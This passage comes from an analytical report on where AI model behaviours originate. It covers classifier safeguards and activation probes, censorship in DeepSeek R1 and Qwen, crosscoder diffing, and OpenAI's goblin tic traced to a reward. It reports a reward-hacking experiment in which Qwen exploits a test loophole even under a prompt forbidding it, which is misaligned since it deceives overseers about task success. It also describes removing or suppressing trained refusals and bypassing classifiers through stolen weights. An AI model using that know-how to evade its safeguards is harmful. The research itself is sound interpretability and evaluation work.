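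*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations, and added an estimated 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The 0.38 and the 0.1 cannot be read as before and after figures, because the first is a measured increase on Claude's own traffic and the second is a setting that the researchers chose on a different collection.

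Some refusals that annoy users happen because the classifier is applying its rules correctly. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, where the original code is missing. Anthropic drew this line because attackers more often work from compiled programs, and it accepts that some people with innocent purposes will be refused. It counts a block as a false positive only if it did not intend the rules to cover that request. By that measure, Anthropic says Fable 5.1 does better than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The company deliberately chose the wider margin because the model is more capable. Retraining the classifier could reduce the unintended blocks, but removing the intended ones would require changing the rules.

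### A classifier that reads the model's activations

The original classifiers took text as input. The current design has two stages. The first is a *linear probe* that screens all traffic using the main model's activations. It takes the activations *h* for a token and computes *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is a list of learned numbers, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. When the probe flags a conversation as related to cybersecurity, the system passes the conversation to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier, and uses both results to determine whether to block.

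The arrangement saves computation because the main model calculates its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work, and the more compute-intensive classifier runs only on flagged traffic. It may also catch more harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe trained on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' mistakes did with each other. Two detectors that each miss one harmful request in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten if they always miss the same requests.

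Such a probe is hard to classify as either part of the model or external to it. It is external in the sense that deleting it would leave the model's activations and next-token probabilities unchanged. The withdrawn safeguard for AI development would not have been external in this sense, because steering changes the activations.

But the probe, unlike a text classifier, depends on the main model's weights, because the numbers in *w* have meaning only for the network used to train them. When Anthropic put similar defences on Opus 4.8 for outside testers, it could reuse the text classifier but had to train a new probe, and it warned that the two systems were therefore not identical. An owner who fine-tunes the main model may also have to check or retrain the probe, even if the rules stay the same.

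The probe's success is also only correlational evidence about how the main model refuses by itself. This is a real concern because the researchers trained the probe to reproduce an external classifier's scores. They therefore selected *w* for its agreement with a classifier that reads text, not for any role in Claude's own behaviour.

### Which component refused?

A Fable customer can often tell a classifier's action from the main model's. In the June card, Anthropic describes these signals:

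| What the customer sees | What acted |
|---|---|
| A blocked API request, with a reason for the refusal and a structured category | A classifier |
| A notice in the app, or a record in the API response, that another model answered | A classifier, after which Opus wrote the reply |
| An ordinary reply that declines, with neither signal | Most likely the main model |

Developers who want to know why their product refuses customers' requests should therefore store the whole API response, because the text alone doesn't include this information. They can then use the stored categories to count refusals by component and subject.

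The signals do not always identify the cause of a reply. After a fallback, Opus may itself decline, in which case the refusal comes from a model the customer did not choose. A reply in the last row could come from the weights or the system prompt, and separating those requires the kind of prompt ablation described for Grok. A category gives only the subject the classifier detected, not the words that triggered it.

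All of this depends on the company marking what its safeguards do. Fable's first safeguard for AI development would have acted without any such marking, and users of the DeepSeek app had to infer that there was a filter from how the app answered.

### Testing with the classifiers off

People who assess a model's dangerous abilities usually want to test it without the classifiers. With them on, a hacking test of Fable mostly measures how often the safeguard fires and how well Opus performs afterwards. Anthropic therefore ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos with safeguards off, explaining that the underlying model's ability matters most for assessing risk and that vetted customers will have access to that ability. Another reason to test without classifiers is that a thief who copied the weights could run the model without them. In June, Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced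 state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities by theft or similar means.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, also tested Mythos 5's abilities before release. In a simulated attack on a small company network, early versions of the model completed the whole sequence in 6 of 10 attempts, matching an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The network had no active defenders, so the result measures the model's skill under easy conditions. It is little evidence of what a member of the public could do with Fable.

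The model can still refuse harmful requests when the classifiers are switched off, because fine-tuning trained refusals into its weights, so a low score could mean either that it cannot do the task or that it declined to try. For much of its testing on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version, without the training that produces these refusals. That version's weights differ from those of the final Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the relevant abilities to be broadly similar but did not directly compare the two versions' performance.

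## DeepSeek R1 and Qwen: refusals in the app and refusals in the weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek's chat app would not discuss certain political subjects and, unlike Fable, never showed users which component had refused. But in January 2025 DeepSeek had also published the weights of R1, the reasoning model behind the app. Anyone with enough hardware could run R1 without DeepSeek's servers and see which refusals remained.

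### Running the weights without the service

A political refusal in the app could come from a filter on the server or from the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, says that Chinese developers apply legal restrictions both in training and through API-level filters. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, also mentions alignment training and keyword filters, which are very simple external classifiers.

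An investigator can separate refusals in the app from refusals in the weights by sending the same questions to the service and to a copy of the weights on her own machine. This is the reverse of the comparison Lin recommends, since it keeps the weights the same and removes the filters.

| The service | The weights alone | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answer | Something outside the weights produced the refusal |
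| Refuses | Refuse | The weights are enough to produce it, and a filter may exist as well |
| Answers | Refuse | The service uses different instructions or different weights |

R1 belongs in the second row. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that it still censored political questions about China when people ran it privately. To their knowledge, it was the first model to do so, as earlier reports had mostly concerned web chatbots, including those built on Alibaba's Qwen models. The app's filter may also block replies that the weights alone would give. Measuring the filter's contribution would require comparing refusal rates in the app and in the privately run model on the same questions.

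The test fails if the two set-ups use different weights, which is an easy mistake to make with R1. The full model is far too large for a home computer, but DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1 (trained on its answers), all with "R1" in their names. When Naseh and colleagues gave these smaller models about 10,000 prompts that R1 had censored, the models censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent. Someone who tried one of them on a laptop could wrongly conclude that all the censorship happened on DeepSeek's servers.

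### Refusals specific to R1

A model may refuse a question about China for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. Naseh and colleagues found an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 per cent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting, which most assistants would decline.

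They therefore built their own collection. They drew up 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but that China Digital Times, an independent media organisation, had archived. They had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions and searched large collections of Twitter and Reddit posts for questions people had asked. After removing every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe or harmful, they gave the rest to R1 and kept the ones it censored, which left about 10,030 prompts in English.

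R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the censored replies the space for reasoning was empty. In 97.3 per cent of these replies, R1 gave a stock positive statement about China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. In the other 2.7 per cent, it explicitly refused. An auditor who searched only for phrases such as "I cannot answer" would have missed nearly all the censored replies.

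These percentages are shares of replies that Naseh and colleagues had already selected as censored, so they do not measure how often R1 censors. That rate can be roughly estimated from GPT-4o's questions, which make up 10.3 per cent of the collection. About 1,030 of the original 1,164 are therefore in it, which means that nearly nine in ten passed the safety check and were then censored. In a separate test with 30 new questions on each of 96 topics, R1 censored every question on 66 topics, and its lowest rate was 67 per cent, for the Great Leap Forward. Both estimates concern topics that Chinese censors had already targeted, and R1 may well answer other questions about China normally.

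Empty reasoning is a useful marker, but it probably misses some cases. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which R1 mentioned sensitive terms in its reasoning and then left them out of its answer. For nearly all of the 99 topics charted in the paper, these terms appeared more often in the reasoning than in the answer. Some of this difference could be due to length, since the reasoning is often longer than the answer. A fair test would compare these counts with equivalent counts for harmless topics.

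Whether R1 censors a prompt depends partly on the language. Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81.3 per cent in Korean and 61.2 per cent in Farsi. The English figure is 100 per cent because they had selected only prompts that R1 censored in English. They suggest that the differences may reflect the emphasis each language received in training, but the outputs alone cannot confirm this.

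### How little training it takes

The same researchers also tested whether training could produce this censorship. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 1,000 reasoning examples plus either ten or thirty of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model censored its answers to 82 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan when trained on ten such answers, and 95.5 per cent when trained on thirty. Its scores in mathematics and science changed little, but the censorship spread to other subjects sensitive in China.

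So a training set with about 3 per cent censored answers is enough to make a small model censor, but DeepSeek could have produced the behaviour in R1 in another way. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4 per cent of the prompts, which suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its own later training. The gap between the two models looks larger than it is because the researchers chose the prompts based on how R1 responded to them. They also accessed V3 through Microsoft's Azure service, and hosting companies can add their own filters.

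*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites Naseh and colleagues for the claim that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but the rates for DeepSeek's own six distilled models show that they mostly did not inherit the censorship, perhaps because the roughly 800,000 training samples contained few censored answers.

### Later DeepSeek and Qwen models

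All of this describes one model from early 2025. Tests from 2026 suggest that its successors still treat Chinese politics differently, though often without refusing.

In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with information operations, DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of benign requests and 18 per cent of requests based on claims critical of China. Many of those claims are standard in Western reporting. The gap between the two rates was 55 percentage points for the larger V4 Pro and below 10 points for ten of the nineteen models tested. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests than with the benign ones.

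*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), whose tests include DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 Max, found that models deflected 23 per cent of political requests in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. These answers pointed the user to official channels, buried the reply in qualifications or otherwise avoided helping. Because they contain no explicit refusal, they would be scored as compliance in a count of refusals.

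Some newer Qwen models seem to have stopped refusing. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) recorded no refusals from two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, but their answers in Chinese scored 5, the maximum, for slant towards the official line. If an auditor had tracked only refusals from one Qwen generation to the next, the censorship would have seemed to disappear.

The same paper shows that small samples can mislead. With eight prompts, a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 seemed to refuse CCP-sensitive questions 75 percentage points more often than comparable ones. With 32 prompts, the difference was −3 points. For Moonshot's Kimi-K2, the difference fell from 88 points to 9.

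The newer models' censorship also does not seem to pass automatically to models trained on their outputs. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by CTGT, a company that sells distilled models. CTGT distilled a model for financial work from V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model answered that there was. This agrees with the results for R1's distilled models, but the test covered only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

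### A retrained R1

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, was one of the groups that retrained R1. It trained the model further on a multilingual set of 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and released the result as R1-1776. Perplexity reported that the new model kept R1's reasoning ability.

Naseh and colleagues checked the retraining independently by sending R1-1776 all 10,030 prompts. They found no stock statements, explicit refusals or cases of reasoning followed by a refusal, which is strong evidence that the retraining worked on these prompts. However, they used Perplexity's API, so they tested the company's service and not the weights alone.

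An uncensored answer can still be wrong. The researchers also had full answers from the original R1 to the same prompts, and asked GPT-4.1 which model's answer was more accurate. It chose R1-1776's in only 42 per cent of comparisons. In one case R1-1776 had described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, which GPT-4.1 marked as false. GPT-4.1 can also make mistakes, but the result is a good reason to check a retrained model for accuracy as well as for refusals.

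### One dictionary for two models

The tests so far show that the behaviour is in the weights, but not which computation produces it. One way to look for that computation is *model diffing*, comparing two models to find what one has and the other lacks. Researchers cannot simply subtract one model's activations from the other's, because activations are lists of numbers and the same position may represent different things in each model. The lists may also differ in length if the models come from different developers.

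A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. Researchers give both models the same text *x* and record their activations, *h*ᴬ and *h*ᴮ. The crosscoder reads both and computes a single list of feature strengths, *f*₁(*x*), *f*₂(*x*) and so on, most of them zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations from that one list, using a separate set of directions for each model:

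*ĥ*ᴬ = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*)·*d*ⱼᴬ + *b*ᴬ

*ĥ*ᴮ = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*)·*d*ⱼᴮ + *b*ᴮ

Every feature *j* therefore has one strength and two directions, *d*ⱼᴬ for model A and *d*ⱼᴮ for model B. The constants *b*ᴬ and *b*ᴮ do not depend on the text. If a feature helps to rebuild A's activations but not B's, training should shrink *d*ⱼᴮ towards zero. Researchers can thus compare the lengths of the two directions. Similar lengths suggest that the models share the feature, and a length near zero for one model suggests that the feature exists only in the other.

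### Shared concepts mislabelled as new

Early users of crosscoders compared a pretrained model with its fine-tuned chat version. They found many features with no direction in the pretrained model and thought fine-tuning had introduced them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these features were already in the pretrained model.

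The error came from the penalty that kept most features at zero. For each feature, the original crosscoder paid a cost of

*f*ⱼ(*x*)·(‖*d*ⱼᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ⱼᴮ‖),

where ‖*d*‖ is the length of a direction. Take A as the pretrained model and B as the chat model. If a concept is present in A but weaker than in B, a direction for it in A may cost more than it saves in accuracy. Training then cuts that direction to zero, and the concept becomes part of A's unexplained error. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

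The other problem is called *latent decoupling*. Suppose both models use a concept at strength *f*. One shared feature adds *f*(‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖) to the sparsity penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add the same amount, *f*‖*d*ᴬ‖ + *f*‖*d*ᴮ‖, so training doesn't favour the shared feature. If training produces separate features instead, a concept that both models have appears as two features that each seem unique to one model.

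To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues checked whether each feature that seemed to belong only to the chat model also appeared in the pretrained one. For each model, they computed β, the multiple of the feature that best fitted the model's unexplained error, then divided the pretrained model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the pretrained model's error contains almost nothing of the feature, and a high ratio is a sign of shrinkage. A second ratio, calculated from the rebuilt activations instead of the errors, detects decoupling.

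They tried this on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, and most of them failed the check.

The *BatchTopK* version replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts, on average 100 per text in this experiment, and sets the rest to zero. The limit does not penalise long directions, which removes the pressure to shrink useful ones. It also discourages duplicates, because two copies of a shared concept take up two places where one would do. With this version, most of the features labelled as unique to the chat model passed the check.

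Those features also affected behaviour. The researchers added the chat model's features to the pretrained model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 features that scored as most specific to the chat model in the new version and split them in half. Adding the more specific half closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, and adding the other half closed 6 per cent. With the original crosscoder, the half that seemed more specific did slightly worse than the other half.

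Several of the confirmed features concern refusal. One responds to a request for instructions to build a bomb but not to a remark about disliking French people, and another responds to the remark but not the request. But Minder and colleagues cannot tell whether fine-tuning created such a feature or only changed when an existing one becomes active.

### Comparing models from different developers

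A crosscoder can also miss real differences between models from different developers. A feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces two errors at once, so training favours shared features and learns the unique ones late or not at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, propose the *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, which divides the dictionary before training into one shared section and one section for each model. For every feature in a model's own section, the other model's direction is fixed at zero. In their main runs, 90 per cent of the 131,072 features were shared, and each model had 5 per cent, or about 6,550 features.

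Different models also split text into different tokens. One may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers therefore matched stretches of text and used the activations at the last token of each.

They first tried the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of the 102 than the older designs did, but generally produced more false positives. They accept this trade-off because an auditor can test and discard a false lead but cannot follow up a feature the tool missed.

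Training can fill the private sections even if the models don't differ in that many ways, so false positives are a serious concern in real models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore scored features for exclusivity. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a feature, and steered both models with that feature. Claude Opus 4.1 then judged how similar the effects were, and a feature got the maximum score of 5 if its effects on the two models had nothing in common.

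A maximum score does not establish that the other model lacks the concept. One of their examples with this score is a Llama feature for floating islands. Steering made Llama describe a floating island resort, while Qwen, steered with the translated feature, only repeated phrases about "the user". Qwen's training text surely mentioned floating islands, so it is more likely that the map failed to find where Qwen represents them. Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to mean that the other model has no directly matching direction, and they accept that it may still have the concept.

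### Political features in Qwen and Llama

They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then a small DeepSeek model with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They report that most features in the private sections did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The features they highlight had readable labels and changed the model's output when steered.

| Feature | When amplified | When suppressed |
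|---|---|---|
| "CCP alignment" in Qwen3-8B | Strongly pro-government statements | Answers a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses |
| "American exceptionalism" in Llama | Assertions of American superiority | No notable effect |
| "Copyright refusal" in GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses even a sandwich recipe, citing copyright | Attempts the protected text but mostly invents it |

For Qwen, the researchers scored answers to 30 questions on sensitive subjects such as Tibet and press freedom. Amplifying the feature raised the score for agreement with the Chinese government and suppressing it lowered the score, while the answers stayed coherent. Steering with it had almost no effect on Llama. This is good evidence that the feature is enough to push Qwen towards the official line. The evidence that Qwen needs the feature for its normal refusals is weaker. Strong suppression can go beyond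 removing the feature and push the activations past zero in the opposite direction, which might produce franker answers even if the feature had played little part in the refusal.

Amplifying the Llama feature is enough to produce boasts about the United States, but suppressing it changes nothing notable, so Llama's ordinary answers do not depend on the feature. Llama's answer to the example question was already balanced, which left little for suppression to remove. In these tests, Qwen censored without any steering, while Llama expressed strong exceptionalism only when the researchers induced it, so the two features are less alike than their names suggest.

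Qwen's CCP feature was also easier to find again than the American one. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the CCP feature appeared in all five runs and the American feature in four. The five runs seem to combine three random starts with two runs that had smaller private sections. The American feature appeared in two of the three random starts. Narrower Qwen features, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in two or three of the five runs.

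Anthropic counts a similar CCP feature in the DeepSeek model as a replication. However, DeepSeek built that model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The feature could have come with Alibaba's weights, so the two results are not independent. They also do not show that the full-size R1, which Naseh and colleagues studied, has such a feature.

The researchers had expected political features because of earlier work on R1's refusals, but they had not expected the copyright feature. The copyright feature is therefore better evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for. Some other features were active on relevant text but had no consistent effect under steering, so the evidence for them is only correlational. One of these was a feature for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

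### Where the CCP feature came from

None of this shows whether Alibaba trained Qwen to give such answers or Qwen picked them up from its training text without anyone intending it. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from, and Anthropic says that the method "does not determine their origin".

The first explanation is plausible because Chinese law gives developers a motive. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, rules from 2017 and 2020 require content filtering and set penalties for companies that do not comply. These rules do not show what Alibaba did, however. The experiment with state-scripted text in *Nature* makes the second explanation plausible too, since a model can absorb the official line from documents that contain it. Both could have contributed, and the finished feature might look the same either way.

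Alibaba could investigate by retraining the model without the suspect data. Outsiders could compare a pretrained Qwen model with its fine-tuned version if they have both sets of weights. If the pretrained model already gave the official line, fine-tuning could not be the whole explanation. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder may be the wrong tool for that comparison, because Jiralerspong and Bricken found in early trials that it had trouble isolating the features that differed between pretrained and fine-tuned versions of the same model.

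## ChatGPT's goblins: a habit traced to a reward signal

Outsiders could not establish where Qwen's political feature came from because they had neither its training data nor its rewards. OpenAI had both for its own models when they began to mention goblins in metaphors on unrelated subjects. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one answer about how "ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, named a reward signal as the root cause.

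OpenAI's evidence comes from comparing logs, rewards and training data. OpenAI does not report examining the models' internals or retraining a model without the suspect reward, so its case is mostly correlational, though some steps are much stronger than others.

### The first counts

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. Users had complained that its new model, GPT-5.1, was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common.

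This is a correlation between a launch date and a word count. Users and their questions also change from month to month, and OpenAI published no absolute rates. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a verbal tic as an expression that recurs with little connection to what the passage needs, and recommends comparing a model's text with other writing for similar purposes and audiences. By that definition, a goblin in an answer about Tolkien is not a tic. OpenAI later classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

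### The Nerdy personality

The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in responses that used the "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added its own system prompt. The prompt for Nerdy described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

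OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the figures are still correlational, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more about fantasy games. Sending the same questions with and without the Nerdy prompt (prompt ablation) would remove this difference between users. It would show whether the prompt triggers the goblins, but not why the model responds to it that way. The part of the prompt that OpenAI published mentions no creatures.

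### Auditing the reward

OpenAI suspected that the habit came from the reinforcement learning that taught its models to follow personality instructions. It had designed one of the reward signals to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to help compare training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward was higher for the outputs containing those words.

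Comparing outputs within a task was a good choice because some tasks might both invite creature metaphors and earn high scores. The result is also unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16, and 21 coin tosses produce 16 or more heads only about 1.3 per cent of the time. But OpenAI did not report how large the difference in scores was or give figures for its other rewards.

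The audit still shows only a correlation. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful throughout, so the reward could have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. OpenAI could test this without retraining the model by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same output and scoring it again, but it reports no such intervention.

A score for the whole output also reinforces the word, so this matters less for training than it might seem. In a simplified model, each round of training multiplies the probability of every output by *e*^(η*R*), where *R* is its reward and η the size of the step, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If outputs with the word score δ higher than outputs without it, the odds of the word grow by a factor of *e*^(ηδ) per round. If ηδ is 0.05 (an invented value) and the word starts in 1 output in 1,000, it appears in about 13 per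 cent of outputs after 100 rounds, so a small but steady preference is enough to produce a conspicuous habit.

### Why the habit spread to other prompts

The Nerdy reward applied only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1 to 10 per cent, the rate without it might have risen from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent.

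This result would be expected if the reward had changed something in the weights that the model uses under either condition, or if another part of the training favoured creatures under every prompt. OpenAI varied the prompt but not the reward, so the result is only correlational evidence that the reward caused the spread.

Controlled experiments on small models make the explanation more plausible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated answers that all mentioned goblins. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on these answers, each under a different system prompt, and then measured how often each version mentioned goblins under the other prompts. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" spread the habit widely to other prompts. Llama then mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 50.5 per cent under others.

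Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. When the training prompt resembles this default, training changes the part they share. They measured the resemblance before training by comparing the model's average activations under each prompt with its average activations under no prompt. Across four behaviours, habits spread more when they were learned under prompts closer to the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

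They also replaced the trained models' activations with the untrained model's at certain positions in the text. For habits that had stayed narrow, this had more effect at the system prompt. For habits that had spread, it had more effect at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation.

The goblins are an awkward case for this explanation. One of the training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and it mostly confined the habit, with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. But a model's training history can change the result, as a further experiment showed. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, under a specific prompt, or first one and then the other, and averaged the results over three specific prompts:

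| Goblin training | Rate under the specific prompt | Rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, training under the specific prompt barely changed the rate under other prompts. When it followed the earlier training, it raised that rate from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. OpenAI's models may have resembled the case in the last row, if they had already started to mention goblins outside the Nerdy condition.

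These goblin experiments used example answers, whereas OpenAI attributed the habit to a reward. Zhao and colleagues found that a rewarded habit can also spread beyond the prompt used in training. They rewarded Qwen for solving coding problems under a programmer prompt, and left a loophole that let the model supply its own test. Qwen never exploited the loophole before this training, but afterwards it did so in 49.8 per cent of answers under the programmer prompt and 53.6 per cent under a prompt that forbade it.

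### When outputs become training data

OpenAI thinks that fine-tuning on answers written by earlier models, a common practice, also strengthened the habit. A reward makes an answer that mentions goblins more likely relative to the other answers the model sampled, whereas fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce that answer token by token. If the stored example no longer includes the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to give such answers in ordinary conversation. It then mentions goblins more often, and some of those answers enter the next set of fine-tuning examples.

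A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". These examples could have contributed to a feedback loop, but their effect is unknown. OpenAI did not say how many there were or how many came from Nerdy outputs, and it did not report training a version of the model without them.

The loop would explain why GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did when it wasn't using that personality. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward itself could also have produced the increase.

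### What outsiders could find out

Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an outsider's test of five GPT models. The test asked each model ten times, without a system prompt, what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins, and neither came from GPT-5.5. The post took this and similar results as evidence against a training artefact, and leaned towards explaining the habit as a weak state that coding personas sometimes set off.

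Ten answers per model are too few to detect a rare habit reliably. If GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in 1 per cent of its answers, a sample of ten would contain no mentions about 90 per cent of the time. The author had also set the models to reason at length. According to *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about gremlins and goblins* (2026), the evaluation site Arena found the increase in GPT-5.5 especially noticeable outside its high-thinking mode.

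Even careful research by outsiders tends not to establish where a habit came from. Chatbots also overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate", and *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes Juzek and Ward's investigation of these words. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, raw training data or method of picking tokens was responsible. Their results were consistent with a role for RLHF, but they left the question open. Researchers without access to a developer's rewards cannot run the comparison that gave OpenAI its best evidence.

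### The missing experiment

OpenAI could test its explanation with two training runs that start from the same weights and differ only in whether they include the Nerdy reward. If mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy prompt rose only in the run with the reward, the reward would be necessary for the rise under those conditions. The difference between the runs would also measure how much of the habit the reward explains, which none of the published figures do. Adding the reward to a model without the habit would test whether the reward is sufficient to produce it.

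Two more runs, with the creature words filtered out of the fine-tuning data, would separate the reward's direct effect from the effect of reused outputs. Each run would need repeating, because reinforcement learning gives uneven results. In the coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, cheating rates had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 percentage points between repeats. This many runs would be expensive with a large model, so OpenAI could try a smaller one first, although a small model might not acquire the same habit.

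### Comparing the fixes

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and the company attributes the fall to the retirement. This intervention on the live product had no control group, but it supports the view that the Nerdy prompt triggered many of the mentions. It provides no evidence about the reward, because the model's weights stayed the same. Retiring the personality also could not fix the habit in GPT-5.5.

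To address the origin of the habit, OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes can affect only models trained afterwards. Because OpenAI made them together, it would be unclear which one worked if later models mentioned goblins less often. The filter can also remove legitimate uses of creature words, and it will miss the next tic if that involves a different word.

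For GPT-5.5, OpenAI resorted to overriding the habit with a line in Codex's instructions. The line, which Willison quotes, tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. It has no effect outside Codex. Arena, which said it used no such instruction, still saw the creature words in GPT-5.5's answers.

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the lines that mention goblins, so any user can test the effect of removing them. This test might help explain an odd result in the LessWrong post. Asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times with no system prompt and "good" all ten times with Codex's. The author had added the whole prompt, so the goblin line may not have caused the change.

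A developer can also try to stop a habit from spreading in the first place. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

*D*ₖₗ( *f*₀(· | *s*₀, *x*) ‖ *f*_θ(· | *s*₀, *x*) )

Here *f*₀ is the original model, *f*_θ the model in training, *x* the user's message and *s*₀ the default format with no added system prompt. The penalty grows as the two models' answers without an added system prompt diverge. It cut Llama's goblin rate under other prompts from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1 to 64.0 per cent. A developer can use the penalty without knowing beforehand which habit will appear. OpenAI does not mention trying anything similar.

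It is not known whether the changes to training worked. When a user found a gremlin in GPT-5.5's output, an OpenAI engineer replied, "I thought we fixed this sorry," which suggests that an earlier fix had not ended the habit. New versions of GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT in August 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026), but no one appears to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.

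### GPT-4o's flattery

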